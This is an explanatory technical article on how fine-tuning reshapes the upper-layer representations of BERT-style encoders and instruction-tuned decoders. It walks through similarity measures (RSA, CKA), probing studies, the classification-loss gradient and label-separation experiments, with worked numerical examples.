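# How fine-tuning shifts the upper layers of language models toward the output classes of a task

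## Fine-tuning a BERT-style model and what the claim says

Fine-tuning takes a language model already pretrained on a large body of general text and trains it further on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The model's layers turn each word of a text into a series of vectors. Researchers who compare these vectors before and after fine-tuning have often found that the upper layers, those nearest the output, change most. Several studies also report that the vectors in those layers regroup around the answers the task allows. How far this holds, and for which tasks and models, affects how we should interpret the vectors of a fine-tuned model.

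Much of the evidence comes from BERT, which Google released in October 2018, and its close relatives. BERT is an encoder, which processes a whole text at once and produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A decoder such as GPT-2 or Llama instead works from left to right and predicts the next token. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, using two tasks that need no human labels. In the first, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of these, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. In the second, the model predicted whether one passage followed another in the source text.

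### One sentence through twelve layers

Suppose the review "The film is a delight" is labeled positive. A tokenizer splits it into entries from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 pieces. Common words stay whole, while a rarer one such as "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". The tokenizer also adds a special token, [CLS], at the front and a separator, [SEP], at the end. If all five words are in the vocabulary, the review becomes seven tokens.

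The embedding layer, layer 0, gives each token a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the text segment it belongs to (which matters when the input holds two texts). At this point the vector for "film" contains nothing about its neighbours. Each of the 12 layers above then recomputes every token's vector in two steps. Self-attention mixes in information from all the tokens of the text, in learned proportions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. By the end there are 13 vectors per token, or 91 for this sentence. The vectors that one layer produces are its representations, and the space they lie in is that layer's latent space. (Papers that count the embedding layer describe the same model as having 13 layers.)

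Nothing so far yields a verdict on the film. For that, Devlin and colleagues add a classification head, a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each class. The head takes a single vector as input: C, the layer-12 vector of the [CLS] token. The score of class k is the dot product of C with row k of W, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(C·Wₖ) / Σⱼ exp(C·Wⱼ)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Suppose the untrained head scores our review 0.5 for positive and 0.2 for negative. The probability of positive is then 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. If training moves the scores to 2.5 and −2.0, the probability rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to about 0.01.

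After each batch of examples, backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the optimiser shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Devlin and colleagues updated all the weights, both the 1,536 in the head (for two classes) and the about 110 million in the rest of the model. They used batches of 32 examples, three passes over the data, and a learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005, below the pretraining peak of 0.0001. For a dataset of 67,000 sentences, this comes to about 6,300 updates, compared with a million in pretraining. Because a fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained (base) model and trains only briefly, it makes sense to compare the two layer by layer to see where they differ.

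Devlin and colleagues warn that the final [CLS] vector, C, is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, since pretraining used it only for next-sentence prediction. We should therefore expect some large change at the very top from the set-up alone. In sentence classification, the head doesn't receive the layer-12 vectors of the ordinary words. Those words affect the prediction only through their vectors at layer 11 and below, which [CLS] can draw on through attention. The top-layer vector of "film" can still move during fine-tuning, because the layer-12 weights, which all tokens share, and the inputs from the layers below both change.

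One can also leave the base model frozen and train only a new classifier on its vectors. Devlin and colleagues tried this on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations. With the top four layers of frozen BERT as input, they reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.1 on the development data, compared with 96.4 for full fine-tuning. For this task, at least, the base model already contained most of the information needed. The last layer alone gave 94.9, less than the 95.6 from the layer beneath it.

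### What carries the label

In part-of-speech tagging, every token has its own label. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) gives the example "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", where "receives" is a present-tense verb, "the" a determiner and "capital" a noun. The head here takes each word's final vector in turn, so the loss acts directly on the word vectors. Dependency parsing, which finds the word that governs each word, also depends on the vectors of individual words.

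Sentiment analysis assigns one label to a whole text. The usual dataset is SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with sentences from film reviews that people marked as positive or negative. Hate speech detection also assigns one label to each text, such as toxic or non-toxic. In both tasks, a single word often indicates the label, so a word's usual meaning tends to match the label of the text around it.

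MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset, has about 393,000 training examples. Each is a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For the premise "The committee met in Geneva on Tuesday", the hypothesis "The committee met in Geneva" is entailment, "The committee has never met" is contradiction, and "The committee met this week" is neutral because the premise doesn't say which Tuesday it was. The model receives both texts as one sequence with [SEP] between them, and the head again takes the [CLS] vector. The label depends on how the two texts relate, so no word of the hypothesis determines it alone.

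SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains about 100,000 questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. The answer is a span of text in the passage, so there is no fixed list of classes. Instead of class rows, fine-tuning adds a start vector S and an end vector E. If Tᵢ is the final vector of token i, the probability that the answer starts there is exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ). The probability that it ends there is the same formula with E in place of S. The model picks the span from i to j, with j no earlier than i, that has the highest S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ. For such a model, "organised around the output classes" would have to mean something different, perhaps that the vectors of likely answer tokens are separate from those of other tokens.

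### BERT's relatives

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's basic design but trained it longer, on over 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and dropped the next-passage exercise. XLM-R, introduced in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), is a related model trained on web text in 100 languages. *XLNet* (2019) replaced the masking exercise with predicting a sentence's tokens one at a time, in many different orders.

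Unlike BERT, ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) count 12 million parameters in its base version, compared with 108 million in BERT's. Because the weights are shared, fine-tuning cannot change those of the upper layers without also changing those of the lower layers. The model's vectors may still move further from those of the pretrained model in higher layers.

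All five models date from 2018 and 2019. Language-processing researchers still commonly use BERT in 2026, but a finding about a 12-layer encoder needs a separate test before they apply it to today's much larger decoders.

### What the layers held before fine-tuning

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied how BERT's layers are organised before fine-tuning. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on frozen representations to test whether some information can be read from them. For each of eight labelling tasks, the probe received a weighted sum of all the layers, with weights s(ℓ) that sum to one and were learned along with the probe. The weighted average layer number, Σ ℓ·s(ℓ), indicates roughly how high in the stack the useful information is. As a second measure, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer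 than the last, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score.

On both measures, information in the 24-layer BERT-large appeared in an order familiar to linguists: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer model showed the same general order. A word's form alone is often enough to predict its part of speech. On one development set, probes on layer 0, which has no information about context, got 89% of part-of-speech tags right.

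This hierarchy is looser than the summary "word form low, syntax and meaning higher" suggests. Tenney and colleagues found that syntactic information concentrates in a few layers while semantic information spreads over nearly the whole network. Some individual sentences also break the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on lower layers label "toronto" as a city, and the label switches to an organisation (the sports team) only after the probes identify it as the thing that got smoked. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT and found that information is scattered over several layers even within part-of-speech tagging. Tenney and colleagues also caution that a successful probe shows that information is present in a layer, but not how the model uses it.

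### Three claims that can come apart

The statement that fine-tuning shifts the upper layers toward the output classes combines three claims, and each needs its own comparison.

- *The upper layers change most.* To test this, one compares a layer's representations of the same texts before and after fine-tuning. No labels are necessary.
- *The upper layers lose their earlier linguistic organisation.* Here the comparison is with linguistic categories such as parts of speech.
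- *The upper layers reorganise around the output classes.* Here the comparison is with the labels of the task.

*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) states the claim about output classes most precisely. The paper reports that when word representations from sentiment and hate speech models were clustered, there were upper-layer clusters whose words came almost entirely from texts of one class. It did not find this in MNLI models.

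A large change in the upper layers is not by itself evidence that they have shifted toward the output classes. In a simplified example, fine-tuning leaves layers 1 to 11 of a model unchanged, and layer 12 represents each review with only two numbers. Reviews A and D are short, and reviews B and C are long.

| Review | Label | Layer 12 before | Layer 12 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, about the acting | positive | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
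| B, about the acting | negative | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
| C, about the music | positive | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| D, about the music | negative | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before fine-tuning, the reviews cluster in pairs by topic, and afterwards by length. Four of the six distances between reviews have changed, so any reasonable similarity score would show a big shift in the top layer and none below it. Yet the classes have not moved apart, since two reviews with the same label are still 4 apart and two with opposite labels are still about 2.6 apart on average. Real training would be unlikely to produce this exact result, because the loss doesn't reward sorting reviews by length, but a similarity score alone could not rule it out.

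The toy case also shows that a layer can contain the label without grouping reviews by it. A head that used only the second number would classify all four reviews correctly, before and after fine-tuning, even though the nearest neighbour of every review has the opposite label. Similarly, a layer may stop grouping words by part of speech while a probe still recovers the tags. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) found the largest changes in BERT's top layers but little loss of readable linguistic information. Reorganising around the output classes also need not make a layer less linguistic. In part-of-speech tagging the classes are themselves linguistic categories, so a tagger's upper layers could become more linguistic as they reorganise.

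Researchers test these claims by measuring how similar a layer's representations are before and after fine-tuning, using representational similarity analysis (RSA) or centred kernel alignment (CKA). They also measure the distances between classes, cluster representations without labels, and train probes on the fine-tuned layers. In other tests, they intervene on layers, words or components to see how the model's predictions change.

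## Layer-by-layer similarity before and after fine-tuning

RSA and CKA measure how much a layer has changed by describing how the tokens relate to one another within each model, then comparing the two descriptions. This comparison is unaffected if fine-tuning only rotates the layer's whole latent space, since every token keeps the same neighbours at the same distances. Subtracting each token's old vector from its new one would be more direct, but such a rotation would make those differences large.

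### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, researchers run the same texts through both and pick the same n tokens from each. At any given layer, each model has one vector per token. Within each model, researchers compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. These similarities form an n × n matrix for each model. The layer's RSA score is the Pearson correlation between the two matrices, using only the entries above the diagonal so that each pair is counted once.

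Suppose a layer has only two dimensions and we follow three tokens. Fine-tuning leaves "film" at (1, 0) and "superb" at (0, 1) but moves "delight" from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8).

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| film, delight | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| film, superb | 0 | 0 |
| delight, superb | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each column has a mean of 0.467. The products of the paired deviations from the mean add up to 0.307, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 0.347, so the correlation is 0.307 / 0.347, or 0.88. The nearest neighbour of "delight" was the other noun before fine-tuning and is the other word of praise afterwards. So the correlation can be high even when fine-tuning makes a change that a linguist would find important.

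### Linear CKA

For CKA, put the n vectors from the base model in the rows of a matrix X and those from the fine-tuned model in the rows of Y. The matrix K = XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of base vectors, and L = YYᵀ holds the same for the fine-tuned model. A third matrix, H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, has the effect of subtracting the average vector from all the others (I is the identity matrix and 1 a column of n ones). Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, give the linear version of the score, which simplifies to

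CKA = tr(KHLH) / √( tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH) )

The numerator multiplies each entry of the centred K by the matching entry of the centred L and sums the products, so it is large when the same pairs have large dot products in both models. The denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1.

Neither score changes if one model's vectors all rotate together or all grow by the same factor. But CKA uses dot products, so long vectors count for more, whereas RSA uses cosines, which ignore length. CKA also subtracts the average vector first, so it would stay at 1 if fine-tuning only shifted every vector by the same amount. The cosines would change, and the RSA score probably would too. For the three tokens above, CKA is 0.95 and the RSA score is 0.88, so the same number on the two scales doesn't mean the same amount of change.

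Centring can also produce a misleading score of zero. The [CLS] vector is identical for every text at the input to an encoder's first layer, because no context has reached it yet, so subtracting the average leaves nothing to compare. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), a paper on choosing which layers to train, reports this for RoBERTa, with a CKA near zero between the first layer's input and output on several tasks. Anyone who took that score at face value would conclude that the first layer matters most.

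### BERT after inference, question answering and parsing

In 2020, Merchant and colleagues applied representational similarity analysis (RSA) to the 12-layer BERT after fine-tuning it on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. They sampled 5,000 tokens, which gave about 12.5 million pairs. RSA scores can be affected by properties of the vectors that have no effect on the model's behavior. To reduce this risk, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on each task, and averaged the scores.

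On sentences from English Wikipedia, all three fine-tuned models stayed close to the base model in the lowest layers and diverged from it higher up, starting at different depths. The MNLI model changed least, and its second-to-last layer still had a similarity score of 0.84 ± 0.02 with the same layer of the base model. The SQuAD model resembled the base model through layer 7, after which the similarity dropped steeply. The parser began to diverge as early as layers 4 and 5. Merchant and colleagues treat the last layer as a special case because it is particularly sensitive to the form of the task's output.

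They suggest that fine-tuning on parsing affects deeper layers because syntactic information peaks in the lower layers of the base model, so a good parser must carry it through all the layers above. Choosing an answer span also involves some syntax, which may explain why SQuAD falls in between. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate them. The parser also had a more elaborate output layer than the other two models and trained for 20 passes over its data.

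Two features of the set-up probably keep the MNLI score high. Most tokens in a random sample are ordinary word pieces, and the MNLI head doesn't use their top-layer vectors. The sample also comes from Wikipedia, which resembles BERT's pretraining text, and Merchant and colleagues found larger changes on each task's own text.

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, used linear CKA on word vectors and found the same general pattern in BERT and XLNet. They fine-tuned both models on MNLI, SST-2, QNLI (does this sentence contain the answer to the question?) and QQP (do these two questions mean the same?). For every task, the top layers were the least similar to the base model. Fine-tuning on SST-2 changed BERT's top layers more than the other tasks did. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because SST-2 involves a single sentence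 and the other tasks involve pairs. XLNet differed from BERT in that fine-tuning on any task made its top layers very unlike every layer of the models tuned on the other tasks.

They also measured how localised each layer's information is in individual neurons, meaning single coordinates of the layer's vectors. In the pretrained models, this localisation mostly rises with depth. After fine-tuning, it falls in the top layers, perhaps because a high-level task needs many neurons together.

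### Blocks of similar layers

Phang and colleagues looked only at the [CLS] vector, or its equivalent in RoBERTa. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the 24-layer ALBERT-large and ELECTRA-base, an encoder pretrained to spot tokens that another model has replaced. They used 12 tasks, eight of them from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests that includes SST-2 and MNLI. The other four were BoolQ (yes/no questions), Yelp reviews, and the multiple-choice sets HellaSwag and CosmosQA. Every model trained for up to 10,000 steps with the same settings, so that differences between tasks would not simply reflect training length.

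They also compared the layers within a single model. In the base ALBERT, similarity declined gradually with the distance between layers. In an ALBERT fine-tuned on RTE, a small entailment dataset, the layers split into two blocks. Roughly the first 10 layers resembled one another, as did the last 14, but layers from different blocks had little in common. The early block also resembled the base model, while the late block was highly dissimilar to every layer of the base model.

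Almost every RoBERTa and ALBERT model had this block structure, but most ELECTRA models did not. In many tasks, ELECTRA's later layers remained dissimilar to one another up to the second-to-last layer, with only a faint block structure for SST-2, Yelp and one similarity-rating task. Phang and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference, since ELECTRA is trained to make a yes/no decision about each token rather than choose among thousands of words, but they did not test this.

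The late block suggests that the [CLS] vector nearly reaches its final state well before the last layer, and in RoBERTa and ALBERT the top few layers could often be removed with little loss in performance. The change in the upper layers can therefore be one fairly sharp transition partway up the stack, followed by many layers that add little. A comparison with the base model alone would not reveal this, because every layer after the transition would have low similarity.

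Phang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice with different random restarts. For RoBERTa and ALBERT, the late [CLS] vectors of the two copies were highly similar, even though they had moved far from those of the base model. Two runs on the same task therefore arrange the texts in much the same way, so the change is not random drift. Phang and colleagues think the runs probably agree because they started from the same pretrained weights.

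Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, found a different result for the 24-layer BERT. Two copies fine-tuned with different random seeds were similar in the lower layers and diverged toward the top. On MNLI and SST-2 the divergence rose most in the last layers, and on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, it became clear from about layer 13. They measured divergence by SVCCA distance, which matches directions in one latent space with correlated directions in the other and subtracts the average correlation from 1.

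These findings need not contradict each other. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most, while the SVCCA average weights all matched directions equally. Two runs could agree on the few directions that determine the answer and differ in hundreds of minor ones. The findings also come from different encoders, and the ELECTRA results show how much the choice of encoder can matter.

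### Attention and weights

Similarity scores describe a layer's output, but other studies measured how its attention changed. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads. For each token, a head assigns proportions that sum to one and determine how much that token draws from each token in the text. A text of L tokens therefore has an L × L map for each head.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compares each head's attention map before and after fine-tuning on seven GLUE tasks. It flattens the maps into vectors and takes their cosine similarity, averaged over up to 1,000 texts. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP.

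Hao and colleagues compared the proportions with Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is a token's attention before fine-tuning, Q its attention afterwards and R the average of the two, the divergence is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Rᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Rᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between a token's attention before and after fine-tuning is zero if nothing has changed. If the token's attention to two words shifts from an equal split to weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.10. In the 24-layer BERT, the average divergence stayed low through the lower and middle layers and rose sharply in the last ones. The representations changed in the middle layers as well as the last, so attention maps alone understate the range of layers that fine-tuning affects.

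Neither measure shows how much each layer's weights changed. The upper layers' representations can change a lot without larger weight changes in those layers. This is because a layer's vectors depend on its own weights and on those of every layer below it, so small changes in lower layers can add up to a large change at the top. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning changes every layer's weights equally. Yet in Phang and colleagues' experiments, its late [CLS] vectors moved far from the base model's, while its early ones did not.

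In BERT, though, changes accumulated from lower layers seem to be only part of the explanation. Hao and colleagues took a fine-tuned BERT, reset one layer at a time to its pretrained weights, and measured how far the final representation moved. Resetting any one of layers 0 to 10 moved it little, while resetting a middle or upper layer moved it more. Most of the change in the output therefore seems to come from weights in the upper half, although resetting single layers can't rule out a combined effect of many small changes in lower layers.

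The pattern may also have a mundane cause. Merchant and colleagues note that the training signal can weaken on its way down from the loss, which would leave the largest changes nearest the output. Wu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer who made a similar point, but added that in other work the middle layers of XLNet had gained more from fine-tuning. The differences between tasks are harder to explain this way, because Merchant and colleagues trained all three of their models by backpropagation, yet the models changed to different depths.

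### Newer encoders and decoders

Work on encoders after 2020 fits the earlier results. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compared different BERT models and found that layers 1 to 6 remained similar across models after fine-tuning, while layers 7 to 12 varied strongly. Fine-tuning raised the largest distance between models from 0.06 to 0.12. The weights of the attention layers hardly differed between models before or after fine-tuning.

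Most of the recent comparisons for decoders concern instruction tuning, in which a model trains on example requests and written answers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the token vectors of each text and computed linear CKA between the two versions at each layer. In the largest model, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The change is small and, as in BERT, concentrated in the top layers.

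Because CKA ignores a shift common to all the texts, Zhao and colleagues also measured the distance between the average vectors of the base and tuned models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this distance was below 1 for most layers but rose above 12 over the last five. Some of this increase may reflect scale, since they also found that representations grow much larger in magnitude over roughly the last fifth of the layers in both base and tuned models. However, cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude, also showed a shift in the same layers.

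They also measured changes in the weights. For each layer, they subtracted the base model's four attention matrices from the tuned model's and took the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The top layers changed most by this measure. Unlike in ALBERT, layers whose vectors changed more also had larger changes in their weights, at least in the attention part of each layer. The evidence from decoders on attention patterns is more mixed. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that the layers with the largest changes in these patterns varied with the model and the task.

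The choice of text also affects the measured similarity in decoders. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Layers at the same depth were similar throughout the models on ordinary web text, but the later layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction following.

The largest change can occur before the final layer. In one fine-tuned model, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the greatest divergence at layer 22, the third from last. The CKA profile was nearly identical when the researchers paraphrased the 150 prompts or repeated the fine-tuning with other random seeds (a correlation of 0.99 in both cases). They call layer 22 only a candidate location, because CKA doesn't show that the change there causes the model's new behaviour.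 *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) also used CKA to find layers where a model's representations change abruptly, and reports that these layers are the most susceptible to change during fine-tuning. If so, the location of the change depends on the model's existing structure as well as the task.

The final layers of the OLMo2 and Mistral models also changed most during instruction tuning, which has no short list of output classes and adds no classification head. Change can therefore be concentrated near the output even when a task has no such classes.

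### No direction in the score

In the three-token example, "delight" moved away from another noun and toward another word of praise. If fine-tuning had done the reverse and moved it from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the two columns of the table would be swapped, but the RSA and CKA scores would still be 0.88 and 0.95. Both scores are symmetric, so they measure how far apart two arrangements are regardless of which came first.

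A measure of change alone would look the same whether fine-tuning replaced a layer's older features or only rearranged them. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded from the attention maps, together with the gain in accuracy, that the last two layers encode task-specific features. Zhao and colleagues propose that new information overwrites older features in the top layers. Either may be true, but a measure of change can't confirm either on its own.

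The agreement between Phang and colleagues' random restarts comes closer to showing a direction of change, because it means the runs share some structure. But that structure need not be the task's classes. The CKA between two runs would be exactly 1 if both placed all positive reviews at one point and all negative reviews at another, wherever those points lay, but also if both placed all short reviews at one point and all long ones at another.

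## How a classification loss moves the classes apart

Similarity scores don't show which direction a layer's representations move. For the one vector that the classification head reads, a short calculation from the loss function gives the direction.

### The gradient on the vector the head reads

Call this vector h and the correct class y. With wₖ as the head's row for class k and bₖ as an added constant, the class's score is zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ and its softmax probability is pₖ. The loss, known as cross-entropy, is

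L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of L with respect to the score zₖ is pₖ, minus 1 if k is the correct class. Each score changes with h at the rate wₖ, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = Σₖ (pₖ − 1[k = y]) wₖ

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training steps go against the gradient. They therefore move h toward the row of the correct class, in proportion to 1 − p_y, and away from the rows of the other classes, in proportion to their probabilities. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) calls these two parts "pull" and "push".

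Suppose h has only two numbers, the rows are w_pos = (1, 0) and w_neg = (−1, 0), and the constants are zero. The head then uses only the first number. The second encodes the length of the review. A positive review at h = (0.2, 1.0) gets scores of 0.2 and −0.2, so p_pos is about 0.60. The gradient is (0.60 − 1)(1, 0) + 0.40(−1, 0), or (−0.80, 0). A gradient descent step with learning rate 1 moves h to about (1.0, 1.0) and raises p_pos to 0.88.

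If a negative review had the same starting vector, its gradient would be about (1.20, 0) and the step would take it to (−1.0, 1.0). The two reviews would then be 2 apart because their labels differ.

The same rule brings reviews of one class closer together, but only along the first coordinate. Another positive review that starts at (1.0, 1.0) already has a p_pos of 0.88, so it moves only 0.24. The gap between the two positive reviews shrinks from 0.8 to 0.24. If one were long and the other short, their difference in length would not change.

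With more classes, the gradient pulls h in more directions, though still few. The factors pₖ − 1[k = y] always sum to zero, so the gradient is a combination of differences between class rows, and with K classes these differences span at most K − 1 directions. Out of 768 directions, that is one for sentiment, two for MNLI, and 16 for a tagger with 17 parts of speech. The gradient does not directly move h in the remaining directions, which may be part of the reason Merchant and colleagues found so little loss of readable linguistic information.

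The rows of the head move too. On the positive review at (0.2, 1.0), the step for w_pos is (0.08, 0.40), toward the review's own vector. On a negative review at (−0.2, 1.0), the step is (0.08, −0.40). The two steps add up to (0.16, 0), with the length components canceling because length is the same in both classes. If positive reviews were longer on average, length would not cancel and the head would begin to use it. Training would then also move h along the length coordinate.

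### From one vector to the whole model

Real training changes the model's weights, and h moves only as a result. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* describes the lower layers as learning from the gradient on h multiplied by the rate at which h changes with each weight. Because all texts share these weights, each update moves many vectors at once, and the movement of each vector is a compromise among the gradients from different texts.

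BERT has another layer between the final [CLS] vector and the head. This layer multiplies the vector by a matrix and squeezes each resulting number to between −1 and 1. The derivation holds for this layer's output. The gradient reaches the layer-12 vector only after passing back through the squeezing step and the matrix, so its direction there varies somewhat from text to text.

When the head reads only [CLS], the gradient on the last-layer vectors of ordinary words is zero. Those vectors still move as other parts of the model change, but the formula does not imply that this movement will sort them by class. One layer down, a word such as "delight" does receive a gradient through attention. Durrani and colleagues clustered words without using labels and found groups that aligned with the labels. The gradient on h alone does not explain that finding for the last layer.

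In part-of-speech tagging, each word has its own loss, so each word's final vector receives its own gradient. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, mention another design, in which the classifier takes an average of the token vectors as input. With n tokens in the average, each final token vector receives the same gradient, 1/n of the gradient on h. Two studies of sentiment models can therefore find different changes in word vectors simply because their classifiers take different inputs.

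### Measuring the gaps between labels

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured how far fine-tuning moves labels apart. They used five sizes of BERT, from a 2-layer model with 4.4 million parameters (BERT-tiny) to the usual 12-layer BERT-base. The five tasks were part-of-speech tagging, naming the grammatical relation between two words, two kinds of preposition labelling, and TREC-50, which sorts questions into 50 types. They trained BERT-base for three passes over the data and the smaller models for ten. Their learning rate was 0.0003, 6 to 15 times the values Devlin and colleagues used, so the labels may have moved further than in a typical run.

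Their main tool, DirectProbe, divides a set of labeled vectors into clusters. Each cluster contains only one label, and the convex hulls of the clusters don't overlap. (A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points.) If negative reviews formed a ring around the positive ones, DirectProbe would have to split the ring into several clusters. If it needs only one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels.

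DirectProbe tests whether flat boundaries can separate the labels. This is a weaker condition than reviews of one class lying near each other, so a DirectProbe cluster need not be compact. In the toy case at the start, the nearest neighbour of every review has the opposite label, but DirectProbe would still put the four reviews into two clusters with a gap of 1, both before and after fine-tuning.

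Fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters in the last layer of BERT-tiny for four of the five tasks. Zhou and Srikumar obtained the accuracies by training small neural networks on the frozen vectors.

| Task | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3,936 | 20 | 90.76 | 91.67 |
| Grammatical relation | 653 | 46 | 86.74 | 89.04 |
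| Preposition function | 402 | 40 | 74.14 | 74.40 |
| Preposition role | 46 | 46 | 58.38 | 60.31 |
| Question type (TREC-50) | 399 | 51 | 68.12 | 84.04 |

Part-of-speech tagging has 17 labels and question classification has 50, so both tasks ended close to one cluster per label. Having fewer clusters doesn't guarantee a better classifier, though. For preposition function, the number of clusters fell to a tenth while accuracy rose by 0.26 points, well within the variation between repeated trainings of the classifier.

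Before fine-tuning, the larger models were closer to one cluster per label than the smaller ones. In BERT-base, every task except TREC-50 already had one cluster per label. For TREC-50, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters from 162 to 51.

Some of this separability is due simply to the number of dimensions. In a 768-dimensional space, a flat boundary can split almost any 769 points into any two groups. The preposition function data has 4,282 training examples and 40 labels, so an average pair of labels has about 214 examples in total, well below 769. An average pair in the part-of-speech tagging data has nearly 2,000, so separability there is better evidence about the model.

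Zhou and Srikumar tracked the gap between each label's cluster and the closest other cluster during fine-tuning, on the four tasks where BERT-base had separable labels. They measured each gap by finding the flat boundary that stays as far as possible from both clusters and doubling its distance to the nearest points. In the last layer, every label's gap grew overall, although some shrank temporarily during training.

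### Training on one task and measuring another

Zhou and Srikumar argue that the gaps between labels did not widen just because fine-tuning expanded the whole latent space, since the clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts. Stronger evidence comes from their cross-task experiment, in which they fine-tuned BERT-base on one task and then measured the gaps between the labels of another.

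The task they measured was preposition function, meaning what the preposition itself expresses. A closely related task, preposition role, concerns the part that the preposition's phrase plays in the situation. In "she works at a bank", "at" expresses a location, but the bank's role is employer. Part-of-speech tagging is nearly the opposite task, because it gives all prepositions the same tag.

| BERT-base fine-tuned on | Function labels with wider gaps | Function labels with narrower gaps | Average change in gap | Accuracy on function |
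|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Fine-tuning a model on part-of-speech tagging widened the gaps between parts of speech but narrowed the gaps for all 40 function labels. If fine-tuning had expanded all distances uniformly, both would have widened. Whether a gap widens or narrows therefore depends on the labels the model trained on. RSA and CKA could not establish this.

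This is what we would expect from the gradient. Training a tagger pulls every preposition's vector toward the same row of the head, and vectors with the same label draw together along the directions the head uses. But the formula covers only the 16 directions that the 17 tags span, so it doesn't by itself explain why the gaps of all 40 labels shrank. Changes in the layers below could account for the rest.

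Zhou and Srikumar also conclude that wider gaps go with better accuracy. The four rows of the table are consistent with this, but they cover only one model and one measured task. The classifier's results varied across repeated trainings, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points before fine-tuning and 0.7 after. The 0.78-point gain from training on preposition role is therefore barely distinguishable from noise, but the 4.51-point loss from part-of-speech tagging is clear.

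### Movement in the lower and upper layers

For part-of-speech tagging, Zhou and Srikumar computed how much fine-tuning moved each tag's centroid, or average vector. They projected these changes onto the two directions in which the changes varied most. In layer 2, the values ranged from −1 to 3 in one direction and −3 to 3 in the other. In layer 12, they ranged from −12 to 13 and −12 to 8.

In the lower layers, most tags moved in a few similar directions, which does little to separate them. The exceptions were interjections and symbols, which moved in directions of their own. In layer 12, the tags moved in different directions. Zhou and Srikumar say their analysis doesn't explain why the upper layers change more.

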